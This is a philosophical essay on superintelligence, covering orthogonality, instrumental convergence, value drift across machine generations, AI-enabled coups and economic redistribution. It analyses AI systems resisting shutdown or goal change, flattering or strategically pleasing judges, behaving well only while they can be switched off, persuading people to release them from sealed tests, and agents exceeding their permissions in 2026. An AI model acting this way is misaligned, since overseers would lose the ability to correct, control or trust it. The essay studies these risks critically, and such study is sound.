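The gains that Bostrom hopes for depend on what a superintelligent machine would want. Chalmers connects this to an old disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a being could want anything, however rational it was. Kant held that some aims are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Hume was right, a superintelligence will have good values only if its makers manage to instill them. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion, and the resulting machines would be "supermoral".

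Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. Even if Kant is right about reason, the hopeful conclusion follows only if intelligence brings the kind of reason he meant. That kind of reason may already include morality, and a machine could be superb at physics and strategy without it. Reason might also rule out some values but still leave some that aren't moral. Kant's view also creates a problem for engineers, since a machine that can judge values by reason might find the ones its makers gave it irrational and drop them.

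### Almost any goal, much the same means

Most people who worry about superintelligence start from somewhere near Hume. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the worry into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The argument for it is short:

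1. Intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill to pursue almost any final goal.
3. So almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

"Almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system whose goal was to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

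The argument depends mostly on its first premise. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he never minds a pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. He argues similarly about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the abilities needed to understand them. So the thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong about human motivation.

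On this definition the thesis is hard to deny, but it concerns what is possible, not how likely a dangerous machine is. Bostrom also believes that it would be easier to build a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible than one with anything like human values. That is a claim about engineering, which needs separate evidence.

His second thesis is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. It also comes with an argument:

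1. Survival, keeping its present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would each help an agent to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
2. A highly intelligent agent is likely to recognise this and pursue what helps it.
3. So highly intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue these things.

A machine can do more for its goal if it continues to exist. If somebody changes its goal, it will stop working on the old one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This is frightening because people may try to switch the machine off or correct it, and because they hold resources it could use. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not be hostile to humans, but it would have a reason to use the things that keep us alive to make paperclips.

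The items on the list are not equally certain. Bostrom thinks that software would care less about survival than about keeping its goals, since a program can copy itself and needn't mind which copy lasts. An agent might even change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because it wants to become more compassionate. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, imagines artificial minds that regularly split and merge and pass on their memories each time. Such minds would have little use for the idea of a lasting self. He thinks they would resemble neither the benevolent machine nor the psychopathic machine of fiction, and that they might not bother to build successors, which would stop the intelligence explosion. He also allows that powerful and destructive machines might never reach this condition. A machine without a fear of death could still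 be dangerous, because a goal such as making paperclips would still give it a reason to survive.

### Two kinds of intelligence?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual case for danger relies on an ambiguity. They set out the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
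2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes in this way, the conclusion doesn't follow.

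Suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon consider this ability to step outside a task a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that the battle isn't worth winning.

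Now suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a machine that greatly exceeds humans in general intelligence should be able to do so too. Müller and Cannon list some thoughts that the usual case allows the machine to have, such as that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning at Go, and others that the case apparently has to exclude, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find the line between the two lists arbitrary.

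Müller and Cannon seem right that a machine capable of the first thought should be capable of the second. But it could have the second thought without acting on it. It might understand why people value their lives more than a board game and still keep its goal. The machine will decide whether to give up a goal based on what it already cares about, and if it cares only about Go, it will see giving up Go as a mistake. People do revise their goals, as Müller and Cannon point out, but people have many conflicting goals and usually revise one for the sake of others. Bostrom suggests that we let our final goals drift partly because we don't know precisely what they are. A machine that learnt its goals from human examples might have similarly conflicting and unclear goals. Reflection could change such a machine's goals, though not necessarily for the better.

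Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They reply that people who warn of the risk should then admit that extinction is bad only by their own standards. That admission is less awkward when the question is about human interests, because humans can object to extinction on their own behalf. The other repair is to claim that a machine might recognize what is right without being motivated to do it. They think this claim needs a lot of argument, and that anyone who relied on it could drop the orthogonality thesis.

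The case for danger can also survive with a weaker second premise, that *some* machines capable of escaping control could have goals with no place for us. To rebut this, one would have to show that general intelligence makes decent goals likely. The human capacity to reflect on goals doesn't show that, because some very intelligent people have reflected at length and gone on to do terrible things. Müller and Cannon conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound argument, and they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage if people design or use it badly.

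### How strong is the pull towards power?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines the other thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most sensibly don't try, because trying would take up their lives and probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to improve its own mind or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. Some people reply that these steps would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about what the machine wants.

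He then asks what a machine would do if we knew nothing about its desires and had to treat them as a random draw. Let W be a complete way the world could turn out, D(W) how much the machine wants it, and P_A(W) how likely the machine thinks W is if it performs act A. The expected utility of A is

$$U(A)=\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W)$$

and the machine performs the act with the highest expected utility. The draw doesn't favour any outcome over any other, it is symmetrical about the average, and the value it gives to one outcome carries no information about the rest. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, and for any two acts, the machine is then just as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first. This is true even if one act is to seize a power station and the other is to leave it alone.

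With three or more acts, some become likelier choices than others. If the values of D(W) all come from the same normal distribution, the spread of U(A) is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

If a machine's desires are picked at random, the value it expects from an act with four equally likely outcomes varies half as much as the value it expects from an act with a certain outcome, because an average over several outcomes tends to fall near the middle. The gamble is therefore less often the best option, and also less often the worst. A machine choosing between two certain acts and that one gamble takes the gamble about 28 per cent of the time, where an unbiased choice would give 33. This is a mild bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which is far from a drive for conquest. Gallow notes that a machine that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, because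 it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping present desires and one towards acts that leave more choices for later. The second could be large. Suppose one act leads to a single ending, while another lets the machine choose later among nine others. If its desires are random, each of the ten endings is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will keep its options open nine times out of ten. Money, computing power and freedom from supervision all tend to keep options open. He insists that having more choices isn't the same as having more power in any ordinary sense, although the two may overlap in particular decisions. A machine might also dislike what it has to do to get the extra choices. For example, a machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi may not want to interrupt that work to deal with humanity.

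*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The claim that power is a convergent goal is partly true, but it may not be very useful for prediction, because often one can't tell which of a machine's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This exception is worrying because a superintelligence is the agent most likely to have such a chance.

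Gallow assumes that a machine's desires are random only for the sake of argument. He suspects that a machine trained to do a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have a desire picked at random from all the possible ones. If so, neither thesis settles what a superintelligence would do, and a lot depends on how people make it.

### Would a moral machine favour humans?

Even if Kant was right and the machine turns out to be moral, it might still be bad for us. Chalmers says that if a machine values human existence only because it values all conscious or intelligent life, our chances of survival are "at best unclear". A machine that can run minds on computers might find that the resources one human uses would support a thousand happy digital minds. If it wants the greatest total happiness, it then has a reason to replace us. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human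 extinction would be ethically best, though they do not wish to advocate this position. They add that extinction might not involve harming any humans, since people could simply stop having children.

Much depends on which morality is right. Kant thought that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A machine that agreed with him wouldn't kill people to make room for happier minds, however many there were. It would keep its promises to us and presumably let us run our own lives. But it would owe other machines the same respect if they were persons too, and there might be a great many of them. A fair machine could therefore leave humans with a tiny share of the available resources. That share might still be far more than we have now, and we would be much better off living among fair machines that outnumber us than getting in the way of a machine that maximises happiness.

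So people who want a machine that is good for humans have to ask for some partiality toward humans as well as morality. Chalmers recommends, on prudential grounds, that an AI should value human survival and well-being and obeying human commands. Obedience has its own dangers, since the people giving the commands may have bad aims. Somebody who thinks that morality is strictly impartial might call this partiality a prejudice. But most of us are partial to our own children without believing that they matter more than other people's, and it isn't obviously wrong for a species to do something similar.

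### Can engineers choose the values?

If engineers write a machine's goals directly, they can in principle choose its values by choosing its utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. But someone has to specify what people want, which is difficult. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compares this problem to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. A machine told to make people happy might drug them, and if drugs were ruled out, it might find another unwanted method. More intelligence makes this worse, because a smarter machine is better at finding outcomes that fit the instruction but that nobody thought to exclude.

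Developers of current systems rely heavily on feedback instead. A system produces several answers or actions, people or other AI systems judge which are better, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what the judges prefer. Nobody has to define good behaviour, since the judges only have to recognise it. But training rewards approval, which a system might win because it shares the judges' values, because it has learnt to flatter them, or because it has other goals and has worked out that pleasing them helps it achieve those goals. These systems could behave alike for a long time, until one of them found a better way to achieve its goals. The judges also have to understand what they are judging, and a superintelligence would do many things they could not follow. Chalmers is particularly worried about engineers who breed machines by artificial evolution, because creatures that evolved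 to reproduce themselves are not especially likely to defer to another species.

A more ambitious idea is to have the machine aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to talk things over. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this called "coherent extrapolated volition". This approach appeals because it doesn't preserve today's mistakes. If somebody had built a superintelligence in 1700 and given it the values most people then held, it might still be enforcing slavery. But people might go on disagreeing however long they reflected, and their conclusions might depend on which arguments they heard first. It is also odd to take orders from a wiser version of yourself. If a machine told you that you would want it to replace you after enough reflection, you might reasonably object because you don't want that now.

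Engineers who aim at human values also have to decide what the machine should care about. Chalmers says that it could value the things we value, such as scientific progress and peace, or it could value the fulfilment of our values, whatever they are. The first approach might leave us competing with the machine for the same things, while under the second, the machine might fulfil our values by changing them. For example, if you wanted to be a great mathematician, the machine could alter you in an afternoon so that you only wanted to watch the rain, rather than teach you mathematics for ten years.

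Counting only the wishes people have now could fix this problem, but the machine would then keep pursuing wishes that people had outgrown, such as a six-year-old's wish to become an astronaut. We want it to allow changes that come from learning and avoid changes that come from manipulation. People find that line hard to draw even between teachers and advertisers. A machine could remake you without lying if it knew exactly which true remark would change your mind and when to make it.

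### A hundred generations

Even if engineers succeed, they will have built only the first machine in the series, and each machine has to pass its values on to the next. Chalmers points out that a machine that wants to pass on its values may still fail. For example, it might have to create a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get the values just right.

Suppose that the values pass intact from one generation to the next with probability q. If failures are independent, the chance that the original values survive n generations is qⁿ. With q at 99 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent after 100 generations:

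$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

The chance is about 61 per cent over 49 generations, which is enough for a hundredfold rise in intelligence if each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. Keeping a 90 per cent chance over 100 generations would require a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 950 per generation.

There is good reason to doubt that the steps are independent, because all the generations may use the same method. If that method has a 99 per cent chance of always working and a 1 per cent chance of never working, the values have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations, even though the first step is as risky as before. The failure rate could also change. Cleverer machines might be better at preserving the values. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved each time, the values would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. But each machine would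 also have to judge a successor cleverer than itself. If that made the risk grow by a fiftieth each time, the chance of the values surviving 100 generations would fall to about 4 per cent.

Mistakes are also unlikely to cancel out. The most plausible claim of instrumental convergence is probably that agents tend to preserve their goals, which is one of the items on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. If the first machine cares about people, it will therefore work hard to make successors that care too. But if one generation stops caring, it will protect its new values just as carefully and have no reason to restore the old ones. Even a small loss could endanger humans. Chalmers thinks that if a machine valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect humans to survive in the long run.

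One response is to look for a mathematical proof that a machine and all its descendants will keep certain benign values. Chalmers calls this an ideal to aim for but thinks it optimistic to expect the first superintelligence to arrive that way. He also suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first machines have values that weigh strongly against creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He admits this is very far from foolproof, and competition between developers would discourage it.

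### Would it be enough if machines obeyed the law?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it matters more that machines obey the law than that they share our values. He sees the conflict between humans and machines as similar in kind to the conflict between old and young, which societies handle with familiar tools such as contracts. Retired people often dislike the values of the young, but they can live comfortably among them as long as the young respect their savings and property. If the same held for machines, engineers could leave most problems about human values unsolved. Laws are already written down, and courts have long experience with cases that the wording doesn't fit.

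In his reply to critics, Chalmers objects that the old and the young are far less unequal in power than humans and superintelligent machines would be. Humans might have too little to offer in payment, and the machines might have little incentive to respect a human legal system. He cites what has tended to happen when invading societies met indigenous ones, even though both were human. In his original paper, he also suggests that the machines' own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. So Hanson's approach still needs machines whose values fall within a suitable range.

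This seems decisive if there is one dominant machine, or a bloc of machines with the same aims, but less so if there are many machines of roughly equal power, because they would need laws to deal with one another. The weaker ones might worry about the precedent if the stronger ones took everything from humans. But the machines could also write laws that protected only machines, just as slave-owning societies had courts and contracts that mainly protected free people.

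### The case for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky and Soares think these difficulties make disaster almost certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, so nobody knows what goals a system will end up with. They also argue that training a system to behave in a certain way doesn't give it the goal its trainers had in mind, just as natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced a species that uses contraception. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the book's online companion, they say that a superintelligence built with current methods could have any of a huge range of final goals. Its means are easier to predict, just as drivers have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel. They think a superintelligence that needed what we have would take it out of indifference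 rather than malice, and that we would lose and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

One can accept much of this and still doubt that disaster is nearly certain. The case combines four claims: that training will miss the intended goal, that the resulting goal will leave no room for people, that nobody will notice and correct this in time, and that the machine will be able to overpower us. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is about 66 per cent, which is appalling but not near-certainty. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, each claim would need a probability of almost 99 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that the claims support one another, since makers who don't understand a machine's goals will also struggle to notice its faults. This is a reason to raise the later probabilities, but it is hard to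 see how it could raise all of them to almost 99 per cent.

The second claim looks the weakest. Developers train their systems on human writing and human judgements, so the systems' goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals, almost none of which would have a place for humans. The example of evolution is also less bleak than it first appears, because although natural selection failed to make us care about our genes, most people love their children. A machine with a distorted version of our values might still care about us a little. That could be enough, because keeping eight billion people alive would take a minute part of the resources a superintelligence could command. But a machine with a slight fondness for people might prefer people of its own design, who needed fewer resources and were easier to please. This reply therefore gives some reason for hope, but it would be reckless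 to rely on it.

### What can present systems show?

Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI are hard to identify by reasoning alone and require careful empirical work. Some evidence has come from accidents in 2026, when AI agents at more than one company did things their developers had not authorised.

This is evidence that training doesn't yet produce systems that reliably respect limits, even well short of superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that such systems seek power. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task may be doing what instrumental convergence predicts, but it may also have misunderstood the permissions or learnt in training that only finishing counts. The difference matters greatly for predicting what a superintelligence would do, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but not a settled aim.

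More encouragingly, current systems do roughly what their users ask most of the time. A goal chosen at random from all possible goals would almost never produce that behavior, which suggests that training gets somewhere near its target.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. That estimate applies only to the same system in the same conditions. A superintelligence would be a different system in different conditions. Most importantly, people might no longer be able to stop it, and any machine with aims of its own has a reason to behave well while somebody can switch it off.

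Chalmers considers testing new machines inside a sealed virtual world, where people can watch them before giving them access to ours. He concludes that no such world could be completely sealed, because information leaks out as soon as anyone looks. The best chance of success, he says, would require keeping information about humans out, since a superintelligence that had read human texts could model our psychology and work out how to persuade us to release it. Developers now train their systems on vast amounts of human text, so they have given up that precaution from the start. He still thinks sealed tests are worthwhile for early machines. Testing several generations in a row would be more informative than any number of tests on one, because it could show whether failures become rarer as machines become more capable. It would also take time, and some of the people who most need a superintelligence's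 help can't wait long.

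## If the machines did as they were told, who would benefit?

Even if a superintelligence reliably follows instructions, someone has to give them. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complains that people who want to align AI with human interests tend to assume those interests are "universal, neutral, and conflict-free". They clearly aren't. A machine that served a landlord perfectly, for example, might do the tenant a lot of harm. Grba also doubts that technology companies would share their gains with all humanity, given how they behave now. Their behavior is fair evidence of what their owners would like to do, though it's weaker evidence of how much the rest of us would allow.

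### When nobody needs to hire you

Most people live on wages, which employers pay because they need the work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), models what happens as machines take over that work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a human can.) The model divides work into very small tasks, some that machines can do and some that only people can. The economy needs every task, and it can't easily make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another.

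Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of work the machines can supply, and L the amount people can supply. While people are scarce, machines do all the tasks they can and people do the rest, so that output is

$$Y=A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{K}{\Phi}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\Phi)\left(\frac{L}{1-\Phi}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

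Here A is overall productivity, and σ, which is below one, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Wages are high because the tasks that only people can do limit output. But once Φ rises above K/(K + L), there are more people than those tasks need. Some people then have to compete with machines, and nobody will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work.

The table applies the model to an imaginary village of 100 workers, ten of whom own all the machines in equal shares. It sets A at 1 and σ at one half. Wages start at 66 per cent of income, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

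| Share of tasks machines can do | Work the machines can supply | Total income | Wage per worker | Income per owner, including wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 900 workers' worth | 658 | 4.3 | 27 |
| 90% | 900 workers' worth | 1,000 | 1.0 | 91 |
| 90% | 9,000 workers' worth | 5,263 | 27.7 | 277 |
| 100% | 9,000 workers' worth | 9,100 | 1.0 | 901 |

When the machines' share of tasks rises from 68 to 90 per cent, the village becomes 50 per cent richer and wages fall by more than three-quarters. If automation then stops at 90 per cent but the number of machines keeps growing, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck again, and workers earn over six times what they did at the start. If automation continues to 100 per cent, the village is at its richest and wages return to their lowest level. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.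 In their baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within twenty years, and wages rise at first but collapse before that point. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts economic growth after the collapse at 18 per cent a year.

One objection is that new technology has always created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs are new combinations of old tasks. Writing chatbot prompts, for example, was a new job made up of things people already did, such as deciding what they wanted and checking whether they got it. If machines can do all the old tasks, they can do the new jobs too.

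That reply is weaker where customers care whether a human does the work. Korinek and Suh allow that a society might keep "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for humans, and that enough of them would keep wages growing. In the last row of the table, the ninety workers without machines would earn their old wage if the owners spent about 4 per cent of their income on services they insisted on getting from humans. So the wage collapse isn't inevitable, but avoiding it would depend on the ten owners' preference for human services.

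Redistribution would also be cheap. In the second row, a 37 per cent tax on the income from machines, shared equally among all 100 villagers, would restore every worker's original income and leave the owners more than twice as rich as they started. In the last row, a tax of 3.7 per cent would be enough. The economic argument therefore leaves open whether most people would gain or lose from a singularity. That would depend on whether somebody decided to share the income, and the people deciding might not need anyone else's agreement.

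### Taking power without help

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that a government that treats the population too badly risks losing those people's support. Machines that could do these jobs would remove this check on power.

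*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways a small group might seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him personally. Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that armies and ministries later buy. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons. Alignment prevents none of this, and an obedient machine is more useful to a dictator than a human soldier, who might refuse an order on moral grounds.

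An intelligence explosion would make exclusive access more dangerous. A three-month lead wouldn't matter much if systems improved slowly. But if they came to improve as much in a month as they now do in a year, the same lead would equal three years of progress at today's pace.

Rivals would also have powerful machines and could use them to resist. This helps only if nobody gets too far ahead, and it protects the rivals better than it protects the public, since two or three groups could divide power among themselves. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and to share access to dangerous capabilities among several bodies.

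Training machines to refuse to help with a coup is a good idea, but the rule is hard to specify. If a president declares an emergency that the courts call illegal, and the army is divided, the machine has to determine which side is carrying out the coup. The people who train the machine can also remove the rule more quickly than anyone could retrain a human army.

The assumption of alignment removes one deterrent for plotters. They can't use many humans to watch the machines they rely on, so a machine with aims of its own could take the power for itself, and a sensible plotter would worry about that. As engineers get better at making machines obey, plotters have less to worry about, so progress on the danger in the previous section could make this one worse.

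### Institutions that can do without us

People could also lose their influence without anybody seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Governments and markets serve people fairly well, in large part because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. As machines replace people in these roles, governments and markets will depend on people less.
3. So governments and markets will tend to drift away from what people want, and people will be less able to correct them.

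A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. It also has a reason to listen to them, because taxes are much easier to collect when most people pay willingly. Political scientists have long observed that "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue, can more easily ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded by the profits of AI would be in a similar position.

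This makes the cheap redistribution in the village less reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would protect people from the market by making them dependent on the state, which would then have economic power over them. If the state later wanted to cut the payments, people who produced nothing could not threaten to strike.

Machines can follow their instructions exactly and still produce a world that nobody intended. A company that has humans check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Each owner or minister may be content with what the machines do for them but still dislike the world that results.

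In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich, but more and more of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the harsher version, machines outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues call even the milder version an enormous loss of human potential. A hedonist might see nothing wrong with it, but could still find it worrying, because people with no influence over an arrangement that suits them can't do much if it changes.

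The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold so smoothly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driving force and include only feedback that makes things worse, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland: technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems arrive, because people will act on what they expect the machines to do.

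Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that states could use AI to stop unrest before it spread. These are reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to leave it out. Local campaigns have already stopped American data centres, which suggests that Jedlička has a point. However, most people may resist too late. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so workers would be doing well during the years when their strikes and taxes still mattered.

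The comparison with oil states is also less bleak than it looks. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Governments treat pensioners well, although most no longer work, because pensioners vote. These cases show that people can keep a claim on wealth they don't produce. But Norway and the pension system still rely on human officials, police and taxpayers, so we can't infer from them whether votes alone would be enough.

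### Whose machine is it?

Amigud (2024) argues in *The Age of the Intelligent Machine* (*Philosophy & Technology*) that technology serves as a proxy for human interests. A machine has an inventor and an owner, and somebody builds it for a purpose. People who say "we have AI" are confusing access with control. Most of us can use it, but a few companies decide what it does, and Amigud expects any design to advance its designer's interests. He doubts that a rogue machine is the main threat, and complains that those who fear one rarely explain how it would get its goals. Times Higher Education reported that the philosopher Mark Kingwell also told a London audience that no technology is neutral and that we have to ask what interests it serves.

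Who benefits from a tool plainly depends on who owns it. The same is largely true of a machine that acts on its own initiative but on somebody's behalf, as an estate agent does. Making the agent cleverer doesn't change who the client is. If anything, ownership matters more, because the client no longer needs to persuade human employees to go along.

But an agent has to interpret its instructions, and the more capable it is, the more it will decide without asking. A six-year-old king with a brilliant and loyal regent doesn't govern, even though the regent acts in his name and may even serve his interests well. The owners of a superintelligence could be in the same position, approving plans they couldn't understand on the advice of the machine that made them. Amigud's claim is about whose name the machines would act in, and it doesn't establish who would be in charge. It also does little to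 address the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which leads to a result no owner has chosen even though every machine has an owner.

Amigud doesn't think people who lose their jobs to machines have to become "superfluous". If a society valued its members for their own sake, he says, losing a job to automation could be as welcome as early retirement or winning the lottery (though some people might miss having a purpose). He considers such a change unlikely, because a society that stopped competing would fear that its neighbours would overtake it. This is the best argument in his article for treating distribution as an international problem.

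### How could everyone get a share?

Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, which won't work if there are hardly any. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show that the most a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. While people remain the main consumers, they would rely mostly on taxing consumption. If τ is the rate of a constant consumption tax, it has the same effect as taxing both wages and the wealth people start with at the rate

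$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}$$

A consumption tax of 25 per cent is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on wages and initial wealth. The owners of machines pay it when they spend their money, and unlike a tax on robots or computing power, it doesn't discourage anyone from building more machines.

A consumption tax is sensible if the only aim is to raise money efficiently. But an owner who puts all his profits into more machines pays no tax until he spends the money on himself, and meanwhile he becomes more powerful. Anyone who worries about concentrated power has a reason to tax capital directly, even if that slows growth somewhat. Korinek and Lockwood allow for capital taxes as a second-best option, and they favour heavy taxes on profits above the normal return, such as monopoly profits, because such taxes don't discourage useful investment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative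 AI* (2026) also predicts that capital taxes will become more important relative to labour taxes.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which autonomous machines produce most things and use most resources for their own operations. Taxing human consumption would then miss most of the economy, so they propose taking a share of the machines' capital each year and letting the rest grow. In a simple version of the problem, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. If the machines' capital would otherwise grow by 10 per cent a year, this tax leaves growth of about 6 per cent, and people's income rises at the same pace. The proposal assumes that the machines, or their owners, would pay.

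The alternative is to give people a share of the machines in advance. A government can hold shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to have companies that make generative AI pay some of their tax in shares. Under universal basic capital, which *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) attributes to Le Grand, every citizen would own a stake. Korinek and Lockwood see shares as insurance. If AI disappoints, they pay little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces workers, they pay a lot. Companies could also sign windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptional profits. These are the weakest option, since a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough not to pay it. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory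 Council of Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.)

Most of these schemes would help citizens of countries with AI companies they can tax. A call-centre worker in Nairobi who loses her job to an American AI system cannot vote in American elections and has no claim on an American fund. Her own government would struggle to tax the company, because capital moves easily across borders and firms can shift their profits and patents to low-tax countries. Both *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* and *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* stress these difficulties.

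Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) makes a proposal that would work more easily across borders. Private companies would develop AGI under a host government's rules, and investors worldwide could buy shares in them. He thinks this would be more inclusive than a secret national project, and it uses existing law instead of waiting for a new treaty. It would also give foreign governments a stake in the venture's success.

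But people with no savings can't buy shares. If investors bought in proportion to their wealth, the gains would go mostly to those who were already rich. Part of Bostrom's own case for speed rests on giving priority to the worse off, but they gain from an early launch only if somebody gives them what the machines produce. Combining open investment with universal basic capital would help, but somebody would have to pay for several billion people's shares, which would again require an international agreement.

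These schemes all depend on someone to enforce them, too. A share certificate has value because courts will uphold it, and a dictator with an obedient army could ignore it. Broad ownership can make this less likely, because it gives many people a reason to object and leaves no single owner in command, but not if people receive their shares only after they have lost the power to insist on them. The best time to settle the distribution is therefore before an intelligence explosion starts, when nobody yet knows how much there will be to distribute and the people who might lose can still bargain.

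### Has anyone agreed to this?

In October 2025, many AI researchers signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Polls suggest that there is no such buy-in at present. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that month, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, about 60 per cent supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. A similar proportion supported a ban on systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, which would rule out an engineered singularity.

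Both organisations campaign for strict limits on AI, and the wording of their questions matters. The American figure of 64 per cent combines people who want proof of safety first with people who would refuse even then. The first group might support a singularity if engineers solved alignment, as we have been assuming. The questions also didn't cover whether people would accept a safe superintelligence that belonged to a handful of companies. Someone who trusted the engineers might still object to the owners. And polls in two rich countries can't show opinion in the rest of the world, where some people have more to gain from better medicine and less chance of a share in the profits.

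People's preferences can also differ from what would be good for them. Many respondents have probably never considered that a successful superintelligence might cure their diseases, and some might change their minds if they did. Others might become more hostile after thinking about wages and coups. Preferences can be mistaken in either direction, so one can't dismiss a poll just by saying that the public is badly informed.

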